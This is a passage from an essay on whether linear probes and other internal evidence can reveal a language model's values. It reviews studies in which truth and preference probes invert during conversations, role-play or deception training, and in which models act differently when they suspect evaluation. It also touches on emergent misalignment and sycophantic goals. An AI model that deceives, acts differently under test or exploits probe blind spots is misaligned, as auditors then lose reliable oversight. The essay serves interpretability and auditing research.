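A probe can also fail within a single network whose weights never change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks one probe's readings as a conversation goes on. It uses Gemma 3 27B, one of the two models in which Gilg and colleagues found a preference vector, but its probe is for facts. This makes the failure easier to see, because researchers already know facts such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but don't know a model's preferences.

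### Opposite day

The researchers collected yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. They showed the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. This let them study answers the model would never have given on its own. They fitted a logistic regression, the usual probe for a yes-or-no property, to predict from the activations whether an answer was right. They held out a tenth of the questions for testing.

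To summarise the probe's performance on a set of questions, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the right and wrong answers to that question. If the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 on the question about sound in a vacuum, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means wrong answers score higher than right ones on the whole.

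In an empty conversation, the probe cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then added a short exchange in which the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including one in which the model said that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this exchange, the probe scored wrong answers higher than right ones on new questions. A probe for whether answers were ethical flipped in the same way, and both effects also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less clearly.

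Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the right one. They therefore fitted a stricter probe that had to classify answers correctly both in an empty conversation and in an opposite-day one.

### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers tested the stricter probe on two longer conversations. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, but they replayed both as if it had.

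The probe still worked on general facts, but it inverted on questions about the topic of the conversation. For example, after the conversation about consciousness, it tended to score "Yes" as more factual than "No" when the question was whether the model had subjective experiences. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | Right answers in an empty conversation | Right answers after the related conversation |
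|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (after either one) |

The right answers about consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason for including chakras.

The probe's readings flipped in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script. They also replayed a debate in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories had much less effect. The readings barely moved after the model appeared to have written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and they moved only somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version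 showed hardly any.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the representations adapt to whatever role the model is playing. This would also explain why a story has so little effect, since the model remains an assistant that has written some fiction. Another possibility is that the probe was right throughout and the conversation changed what the model believed, but the debate makes this unlikely because the model's beliefs would have had to change at every turn.

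The readings on chakras partly recovered when the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier answers after the user told it that it had been under evaluation. Models often suspect that they are being evaluated without being told. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often say so and guess at the test's purpose, and found that telling models what a test was for changed their behaviour far more than telling them that it was a test. A reading taken in a test may therefore hold only for tests, or even only for tests that seem to have the same purpose.

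### Three explanations

There are three main ways to explain a flipped reading:

- The probe never measured factuality. It tracked something that usually goes with it, such as the answer expected of the model.
- The network still has the information, but has moved it to a direction that the probe doesn't read.
- The direction itself now stands for something else.

A little algebra shows how a probe could flip without any change in how the network represents facts. Let t be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let e be 1 for the answer expected of the model and −1 for the other. Suppose the network stores t along a direction u and e along a perpendicular direction v, so that the activation vector is tu + ev. In ordinary questions t and e are equal, so every example lies along u + v, and the fitted probe will read that direction. Its score is

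(u + v)·(tu + ev) = t‖u‖² + e‖v‖²

On opposite day e = −t, and the score becomes t(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²). If ‖u‖² is 1 and ‖v‖² is 3, a right answer scores 4 on an ordinary day and −2 on opposite day. The network still represents the facts the same way along u, so the score from a probe that read only u would keep the same sign.

### When the probe tracks something else

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised this worry early on, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt an existing probe for a language model's beliefs and found that it classified 82.6 percent of a set of science statements correctly. When they negated such statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, worse than guessing. They pointed out that many properties coincide with truth in a typical training set, such as being commonly believed, or being true and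 containing no negation. Researchers can remove some of these coincidences by choosing better examples, but they need examples they can confidently label as true or false, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in early layers invert on negated statements, labeling true ones false and false ones true, but that probes in the middle layers handle negation well. The early-layer probes were nearly perfect on the statements they had been trained to classify, so a high score on familiar examples does not guarantee that a probe will work on other statements.

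Role-play is harder for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed right and wrong answers after the same character's prompt and tested whether eight earlier probes could tell them apart. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always ranked the wrong answer higher. In Llama 3.3 70B, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when the prompt no longer revealed which answers were right.

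To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues tested them on answers that were either correct or followed the instructions, but not both. In one test, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The wrong answers scored higher on seven of the eight probes, and the eighth probe's readings were usually reversed. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including some questions where the prompt demanded a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the characters in Llama and at least 0.9 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

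This is good evidence that many probes flip because they track a correlate of truth, and it suggests a remedy. But Lampinen and colleagues had already tried something similar with a stricter probe, which was also trained on questions where the prompt demanded false answers, and it still inverted in the long conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their probe only on single replies, so it would be useful to run it on the chakras conversation. If it kept working there, Lampinen and colleagues' stricter probe was probably just tracking another correlate.

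### When the information moves

If the network had only moved the information, the old direction would contain nothing relevant, and the probe could only guess. But inverted scores still contain the information, because anyone who knew about the inversion could reverse them and recover the right answers. Moving the information could be part of the explanation, but something else must also have affected the old direction.

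When a probe fails in a new context, researchers can fit another probe there to check whether the information has moved. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, did this with a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it deceived rivals every time. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on rivals, but a probe fitted to both kinds scored a perfect 1, so the truth could still be read from the model's internal states.

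With allies, the prescribed answer is always the true number, so these examples can't show which of the two a probe tracks. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for truth must score 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Neither score is evidence that information has been lost.

The true number was in the prompt, so the successful probe might have been reading a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe on a Gemma model was no better than chance in the first 16 layers but reached perfect accuracy in later ones, which is more like reading a conclusion the model had reached.

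Fitting a new probe for every context can also be misleading. Jayabahu tried 14 variations of a prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores of freshly fitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1. A single probe fitted to a separate reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1 on all 14. On one variation, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. A researcher using only new probes would have concluded that the wording of the prompt reversed the model's representation of truth.

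Lampinen and colleagues fitted their factuality probes to general questions, so their experiments don't show whether the facts about chakras were still available along another direction. A new probe trained on questions about chakras could test this, but it would need enough of them to avoid memorising the answers.

### When the direction changes its role

Researchers can also measure how far a direction turns. Let v₁ be the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in one context, and v₂ the same difference in another. The cosine of the angle between them,

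cos θ = (v₁·v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared a model told to be honest with the same model told to lie. In the layers where true and false statements first separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. They then turned away from each other and were almost opposite by the later layers, although a probe fitted separately to each condition could still tell true statements from false ones.

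A model's truth direction can change even when the model isn't lying. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) gave models background documents about the statements they were judging. The truth directions with and without a document were most alike in the middle layers, but even there they never fully lined up. The angle between them was larger when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training.

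Yang and colleagues interpret the turn as the model first retrieving the fact and then transforming it to follow the instruction. They found a similar turn when a model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. A simpler explanation is that later layers mostly prepare the answer. A model prepares to say "True" about a true statement when it is honest and "False" when it is lying, so a direction that always represents the coming answer would seem to reverse. In that case, the direction in the later layers would keep the same meaning, and it would be a mistake to call it a truth direction. This explanation works less well for the factuality probe in Gemma, because Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after supplying the answer.

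The best test of whether a direction's role has changed is whether the network uses it differently. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for an internal pattern to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses the pattern, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. In Jayabahu's game, a probe read the truth perfectly from one direction, but adding that direction to the fully deceptive Gemma model's activations made it answer truthfully in at most 2 of 1,000 cases.

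Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, using a different direction taken from the token before the answer, which predicted whether the model would say "yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras in an empty conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. This is the most direct evidence that a direction's role can change, since the weights and the added vector were the same both times. But the effect did not reverse in the conversation about consciousness, and an effect on one kind of direction doesn't establish what happened to the other.

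Whether we find a correlate or a changed role also depends on how we describe the direction. If the factuality direction marks whatever the current speaker would hold true, it has the same role in every conversation, but it marks different answers when the model speaks as a mystic than when it speaks as an assistant. Its reading of general facts wouldn't change, because a mystic also knows that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The preference vector may similarly mark whatever the current persona favours.

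This description fits most of Lampinen and colleagues' results, but it doesn't easily explain those in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. The model played them convincingly, but a truth probe still scored their mistaken beliefs much like other falsehoods. Fine-tuning the model to play a character raised the scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Sturgeon and colleagues presented the statements as the user's words, but they report that presenting them as the model's own words made no significant difference.

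Larger shifts came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. It raised the scores of false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28 and rotated the truth direction, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. It is still unclear why a conversation about chakras inverts a probe in Gemma while playing Darwin hardly moves one in Llama. The models, the probes and the length of the role-play all differed.

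### Part of the state and the whole state

With a flipped probe, the same reading goes with a right answer at one point in a conversation and a wrong answer at another. The model's internal state differs between those two points, so this is not an example of step 3, which concerns systems that match in every internal respect, as Oscar and his twin do. A language model's total internal state is S = (W, X), where W is its weights and X is all its activations for the text so far. The probe reduces one vector x from X to a single number, r = w·x + b. W is the same at both points, and r may be too, but X differs because the model has processed different text.

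The experiments therefore show that what r indicates depends on the rest of S. They don't show that S could stay the same while its meaning changed. An internalist can accept all these results, because narrow content only has to be the same in total duplicates.

Some cars have a speedometer that can be switched between miles and kilometres per hour. When the needle points to 60, we can work out the speed only if we can also see the switch. The speedometer calculates speed from how fast the wheels turn, so if a mechanic fits larger tyres, the car goes faster than the needle shows, and the error can't be seen on the dashboard. A conversation is like the switch because it leaves a trace inside the system, whereas the environment in step 3 is like the tyres.

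An auditor can account for changes in context by examining more of the internal state, or just by reading the transcript, though it may be hard to tell which parts of a long conversation matter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes long inputs and multi-turn conversations as difficult for probes.

Replayed scripts come closer to step 3. A language model's activations depend on its weights and the text, not on who wrote the text. Suppose a model promises a user that it will suggest only vegetarian recipes, and a researcher then pastes the whole conversation into a fresh copy of the model. Apart from rounding errors, the two copies have the same internal state. If both have the goal of keeping their promises, only the first has a promise to keep, because the second never made the one in its transcript. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison was less exact, because their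 conversation with Gemma was worded differently from the script they replayed.

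## What internal evidence can show once the environment is known

No probe can distinguish the model that promised vegetarian recipes from a copy with the same transcript, but anyone who knows where each transcript came from can. Step 5 of the argument is only that neither probes nor introspection can establish *by itself* what a system values. It does not address how much they can establish when an auditor also knows about the environment.

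Let S be a system's internal state, E its environment and V its value content. If externalism is true,

V = F(S, E)

where F is the correct theory of content. S alone doesn't determine V, but it limits V to whatever F would give for that S in one environment or another. An engineer examining the thermostat from the opening example can't tell whether it warms the room or chills it, but can rule out, in any ordinary building, that it is keeping the room at 30 degrees. Someone who knew S, E and F could work out V exactly.

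Chalmers suggests three ways for an interpreter to cope with externalism: use facts about the environment, settle for narrow content, or combine the two.

### Adding facts about the surroundings

Chalmers sees two difficulties with the first approach. It isn't obvious in advance which environmental facts an interpreter needs, and some of them may be unknown. The stock model illustrates the first difficulty. Depending on which theory of content is right, an auditor would have to look in the bin, read the training records, learn the local meaning of "corn" or ask the manager to say what the brewery's copy was aiming at. An auditor who doesn't know which theory is right could still collect all four kinds of fact and check whether they support the same answer. At the mill they all pointed to wheat, so the choice of theory made no difference there.

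Cappelen and Dever would put most of the effort into studying facts like these. They compare looking for content inside a network to looking for the value of money inside a banknote. Examining a dollar bill's atoms, molecules and threads won't reveal what makes it valuable, because its value comes from how people use it. But once we know which notes a central bank issues, we can inspect a note's paper and watermark to tell whether it is real or forged. Cappelen and Dever's definition of externalism leaves room for similarly useful inspection of networks, since they accept that internal states may help determine content.

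They also point out that people have always explained one another's actions without knowing the computational structure of the brain, and are tempted to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant to explaining what AI systems do. That conclusion is premature, because people share a biology and much of their upbringing, which makes it easier to guess one another's reasons, and liars still fool them. Internal evidence did help in the auditing exercise with the chocolate omelette, where researchers found the cause of the odd recipe by switching internal features on and off.

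One of Cappelen and Dever's own examples suggests that internal evidence might provide information that facts about a system's surroundings do not. A programmer trains a system to predict which borrowers will default on a bank loan, then retrains it to minimise the money lost. Finally, the programmer lets it experiment with approving and rejecting loans, using the bank's overall finances as feedback. Profits rise, but the programmer no longer knows which features of an application the system responds to.

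The training record gives the purpose of the loan system's decisions, which is to improve the bank's finances, but it doesn't identify the feature the system detects. Cappelen and Dever imagine a human adviser who, when the bank asks about his method, says he looks for loans that will improve its finances. We would think he was holding something back, because the bank's finances are his reason for looking for some feature, not the feature itself. To find the feature the system detects, an auditor could change the details of an application and trace which internal states respond and which of them alter the decision.

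### Settling for narrow content, or for a rough description

The second approach needs no facts about the environment, because the auditor looks only for N, the function that gives a state's wide content for each position the system might occupy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains why N is hard to pin down. Ordinary words have wide content, so a sentence meant to state a narrow content will usually express a wide one. Defining narrow content as a function doesn't provide a method for finding the right one either. The position also has to include the system's past. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, his thoughts about water would still be about H₂O in the morning, because he acquired the concept on Earth. For a language model, the position would include its training as well as its current job.

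In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers describes a thought's narrow content as the way it divides the possibilities that reasoning alone can't rule out. For example, the thought that water is XYZ fits possibilities where the lakes around the thinker contain XYZ and excludes those where they contain H₂O. To describe these possibilities without relying on the thinker's actual environment, we must avoid names, words for natural kinds such as "water", and words like "that". A complete description of even one possibility would be too long for any human to think.

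Chalmers developed this account for belief-like attitudes. We could extend it to goals by dividing the possibilities into those that fulfil a goal and those that don't. But the restrictions on vocabulary would be awkward for an auditor, who would have to find a substitute for the name "Barclays" to report that a model wants to protect Barclays' customers.

The third approach uses environmental facts where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. The encyclopedia reports the objection that words in such descriptions, like "liquid" and "lake", may also have wide content. Replacing those words with further descriptions may raise the same problem.

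An auditor can manage without a complete solution to this problem if the words in a description apply to the same things in all the environments being compared. "Liquid" meets this condition for Earth and Twin Earth, since H₂O and XYZ are both liquids on either planet. "The customer" would be a bad choice for a model that moves between companies, because it might mean a shopper at one and a supermarket chain at another. This approach fails when the auditor doesn't know how the environments differ and so can't tell which words meet the condition.

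### Is narrow content enough for safety?

Someone who only wants to prevent harm might say that we don't need to know what a system's goals are about, because its internal state and its environment already determine what it will do. Apart from any randomness, the system's behaviour follows three rules:

aₜ = f(Sₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, aₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = h(Sₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

The system's internal state produces an action (rule f), the action changes the environment (rule g), and the new environment supplies the input that changes the internal state (rule h). All three rules can be stated without saying what the internal state represents. Two auditors who agree about f, g and h will therefore make the same predictions, even if they disagree about whether Oscar wants H₂O or XYZ.

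The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar argument to defend narrow content. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth can't, but this doesn't make the astronaut stronger. To compare their strength, we have to put both in the same place. Oscar can get H₂O by turning on a tap and his twin can't, but each would get what the other gets if they swapped planets. Fodor concluded that they have the same causal powers, and that they must share the content that explains their behaviour.

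Wide content can even make behaviour harder to predict. In a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Pierre grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty, then moves to an ugly part of London and decides that "London" is not. He never realises that they are the same city. If we know only that he thinks this city is both pretty and not pretty, we can't say whether he would accept a free trip there, because that depends on which name is on the ticket. Similarly, a model might be told to protect a pension fund and to empty account 4417, with no sign that the account belongs to the fund. What it does will depend on which label it sees.

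Burge replied to Fodor that even if surgeons could replace a heart with a similar organ that normally pumps waste, we would still call them different organs, because we identify an organ's powers by what it does in its normal environment. Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. Fodor's comparison can help an auditor predict what a component would do if someone moved it, while Burge's can help the auditor decide whether the component is working properly.

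Other philosophers also give narrow and wide content different roles. *Content for psychology* argues that psychology should use narrow content but accepts wide content for some everyday purposes. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that computational states can help explain an agent's thoughts about the world even if we identify those states without mentioning what they represent.

The three rules are less useful to an auditor than they seem. The auditor has f and h, because they are the network, but can't have all of g, because it includes everyone who will ever deal with the system. An audit before release can at best show that the system would behave acceptably in every environment on a list, and the list may omit the environment that matters.

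Even if we knew all three rules, applying them would mean running the system and watching it. Chalmers grants that an explanation based on these rules may predict an AI system's behaviour better than one that mentions goals, but he says it would not tell us why the system acted and might miss general patterns. Someone who knows that a model is trying to protect its clients' savings can predict what it will do in thousands of conversations nobody has run. A narrow description of the goal could also support such predictions, if the auditor could find one.

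A developer may need to know what a model's request refers to even when the answer would not help predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer promises to give $1,000 to a charity if a model reports a flaw in its own work, and the model asks for the money to go to "the Harbour Trust". Two charities in different towns have that name, and nothing in the model's training or context indicates which it means. If the content of its request depends on the people it works with, the developer has to find out which trust they support. Sending the money to the other trust would not affect the model's behaviour unless it learned of the mistake, so a developer concerned only with safety might not mind, but a developer who wanted to keep the promise would.

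Narrow content therefore seems to be enough to predict harm, provided the auditor can describe both the content and the environment well. It isn't enough to determine what would satisfy a system or whose interests it serves.

### Simulating the surroundings

Rather than look for goals inside the system, Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing what AI agents do in a realistic simulation with other agents, as trainee pilots practise in a simulator before they fly. Without first deciding what an agent wants, researchers could see whether it persists after a setback or respects its group's norms.

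The other agents affect how we should interpret an action. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for a piece of cheese that both can smell. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Its best move depends on the rival's reasoning, which in turn depends on the first mouse's. The number of calculations needed to model this exactly grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulation instead.

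A simulation for a language model only has to reproduce what the model would read, not the whole world. But what the model reads next depends on how people respond to it, so the simulated people must respond as real ones would. Rajcic and Søgaard use the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term *link uncertainty* for doubts about how well a simulation matches real life.

They also acknowledge what they call a convincing objection, that the population keeps changing. A simulation based on this year's customers may be a poor guide to next year's, when more of the messages might come from other AI agents. To stay relevant, it would have to predict how people will use AI. Developers could reduce the problem by updating the simulation from recent records, but it would always be somewhat out of date.

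Internal measurements could help show when a simulation has become outdated. If a model's activations in real use were very different from any it produced in the simulation, the developers would have a reason to distrust the simulated results. Similar activations would be weaker evidence that the results still hold, because similarity now doesn't guarantee that people will respond to the model in the same way.

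### Values that have not formed yet

Complete knowledge of a system and its present surroundings may still not reveal what it will value later. In a thought experiment from the alignment literature, a powerful AI system is going to look after a rainforest and the people who live there. Its designers can't say exactly what would be good for the forest, so they want the system to find out by studying some part of it. If they chose one inhabitant's toe, we would object that no amount of study would find the answer there, and a rabbit seems little better.

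We would need to explain why the answer should be in a human brain, even though that sounds like a more sensible place to look. People's intentions develop through what happens to them. Someone might decide to become a nurse after caring for a sick parent. Ten years earlier, nobody could have found that intention in the person's brain, because the illness that helped produce it had not happened yet.

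This is a claim about what causes values, and it could be true even if externalism were false. Externalism concerns differences in content between systems that match internally, whereas caring for the parent changes the future nurse's brain as well as their plans. An auditor can detect this change by measuring again later, but measuring again will never reveal a difference in content between two systems whose internal states still match.

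An internalist could reply that the brain already contained a disposition to respond to illness in this way. That is probably right, and a network's weights likewise determine how it would respond to any text. But there are far too many possible texts for an auditor to check, and the auditor would still need to know which ones the model would read.

A deployed language model could acquire new values only from its context, from notes it keeps between sessions, or from further training. A model that works on a project for months might conclude that its instructions serve some larger purpose, write this down and act on it from then on. An audit before release couldn't find that conclusion, but an auditor who read the notes and repeated the measurements every few weeks might.

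### From customer service to trading

An imaginary audit illustrates these limits. An online furniture shop uses a language model to answer its customers. An auditor has the model choose between pairs of customer service tasks and fits a preference probe to its choices, as Gilg and colleagues did. The model prefers correcting mistaken charges to hiding delivery fees. The probe predicts the model's choices between new service tasks, and steering with the probe's vector changes those choices. A brokerage then uses the same model to advise clients and place trades, and its managers want to know whether they can rely on the audit.

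| Finding at the furniture shop | Does it hold at the brokerage? | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A given text produces a particular probe score | Yes, for exactly the same text | Confirmation that the weights have not changed |
| The score predicts the model's choices | Unknown | Choices between trading tasks |
| Steering changes the model's choices | Unknown for trades | Steering on pairs of trades |
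| The model favours helping customers | Unknown, because several goals would fit | Situations in which those goals conflict |
| "The customer" means the shopper | No | The brokerage's contracts and instructions, and cases where clients' and owners' interests differ |
| The score keeps its meaning during a conversation | Unknown for long trading sessions | Choices and scores from several points in a session |

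Gilg and colleagues' probes carried over well to new topics, but the researchers had fitted them to a varied set of tasks. They also refitted the Gemma probe five times, leaving out one of the five task sources each time. The cosine between the new direction and the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, so the direction depends partly on which tasks the researchers include. A probe fitted only to customer service could point in quite a different direction from one fitted to trading.

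The brokerage also gives the model a new role, and Gilg and colleagues warn that probes trained on one persona may fail when a model adopts another. The auditor should therefore collect the model's choices between trading tasks and test how well the old probe predicts them. If it predicts poorly, the auditor can fit a new probe and compare it with one given only the text, as Gilg and colleagues did.

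An auditor could also mistake accuracy for preference. The probes were fitted to choices between tasks, but they also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If a probe gives an honest market report a higher score than a misleading one, the auditor can't assume that the model prefers the trade the honest report recommends.

A single score for each task may also be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared every pair of items in its datasets for seven models and found that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. The model might rank tasks one way by their effect on a client's feelings and another way by risk, and a ranking that hardly affected its choices at the furniture shop could affect them more in trading.

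A model's answers can also depend on the test conditions. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that when eight models answered the same 18 dilemmas in another language, the rates at which they chose each option changed by about 20 percentage points on average, and between two and six of each model's answers flipped. The auditor should therefore test the model in the language its clients use, with the same instructions and tools it will have when deployed.

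At the furniture shop, refunding a mistaken charge leaves the customer better off, pleases them and ends the conversation quickly, so the model's choices there could have come from any of these three goals. The auditor can tell them apart at the brokerage by changing the situation, as experimenters do when they infer an agent's rewards from several environments.

| Situation | If the goal is to benefit the client | If the goal is to please the client | If the goal is to finish quickly |
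|---|---|---|---|
| A client is excited about a fund with very high fees | Warn the client | Agree with the client | Agree with the client |
| A client with sound investments wants to keep chatting | No preference | Keep chatting | End the conversation |

Together, the two situations distinguish all three goals. The auditor should vary the wording and the sums of money so that the model can't rely on a rule about high fees. The auditor should also check some real conversations, in case the model behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. The probe can add to this evidence. If the model warns the client but the probe gives agreeing a higher score, either the probe has stopped tracking the model's preferences or something else, such as a rule learned in training, is determining what the model does.

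Some evidence has to come from outside the model. A brokerage might run one copy of the model on a practice system with imaginary trades and another on the real market. If the two systems display the same text, both copies will place the same order, but only one will spend a client's money. To find out which, an auditor has to check where the orders go.
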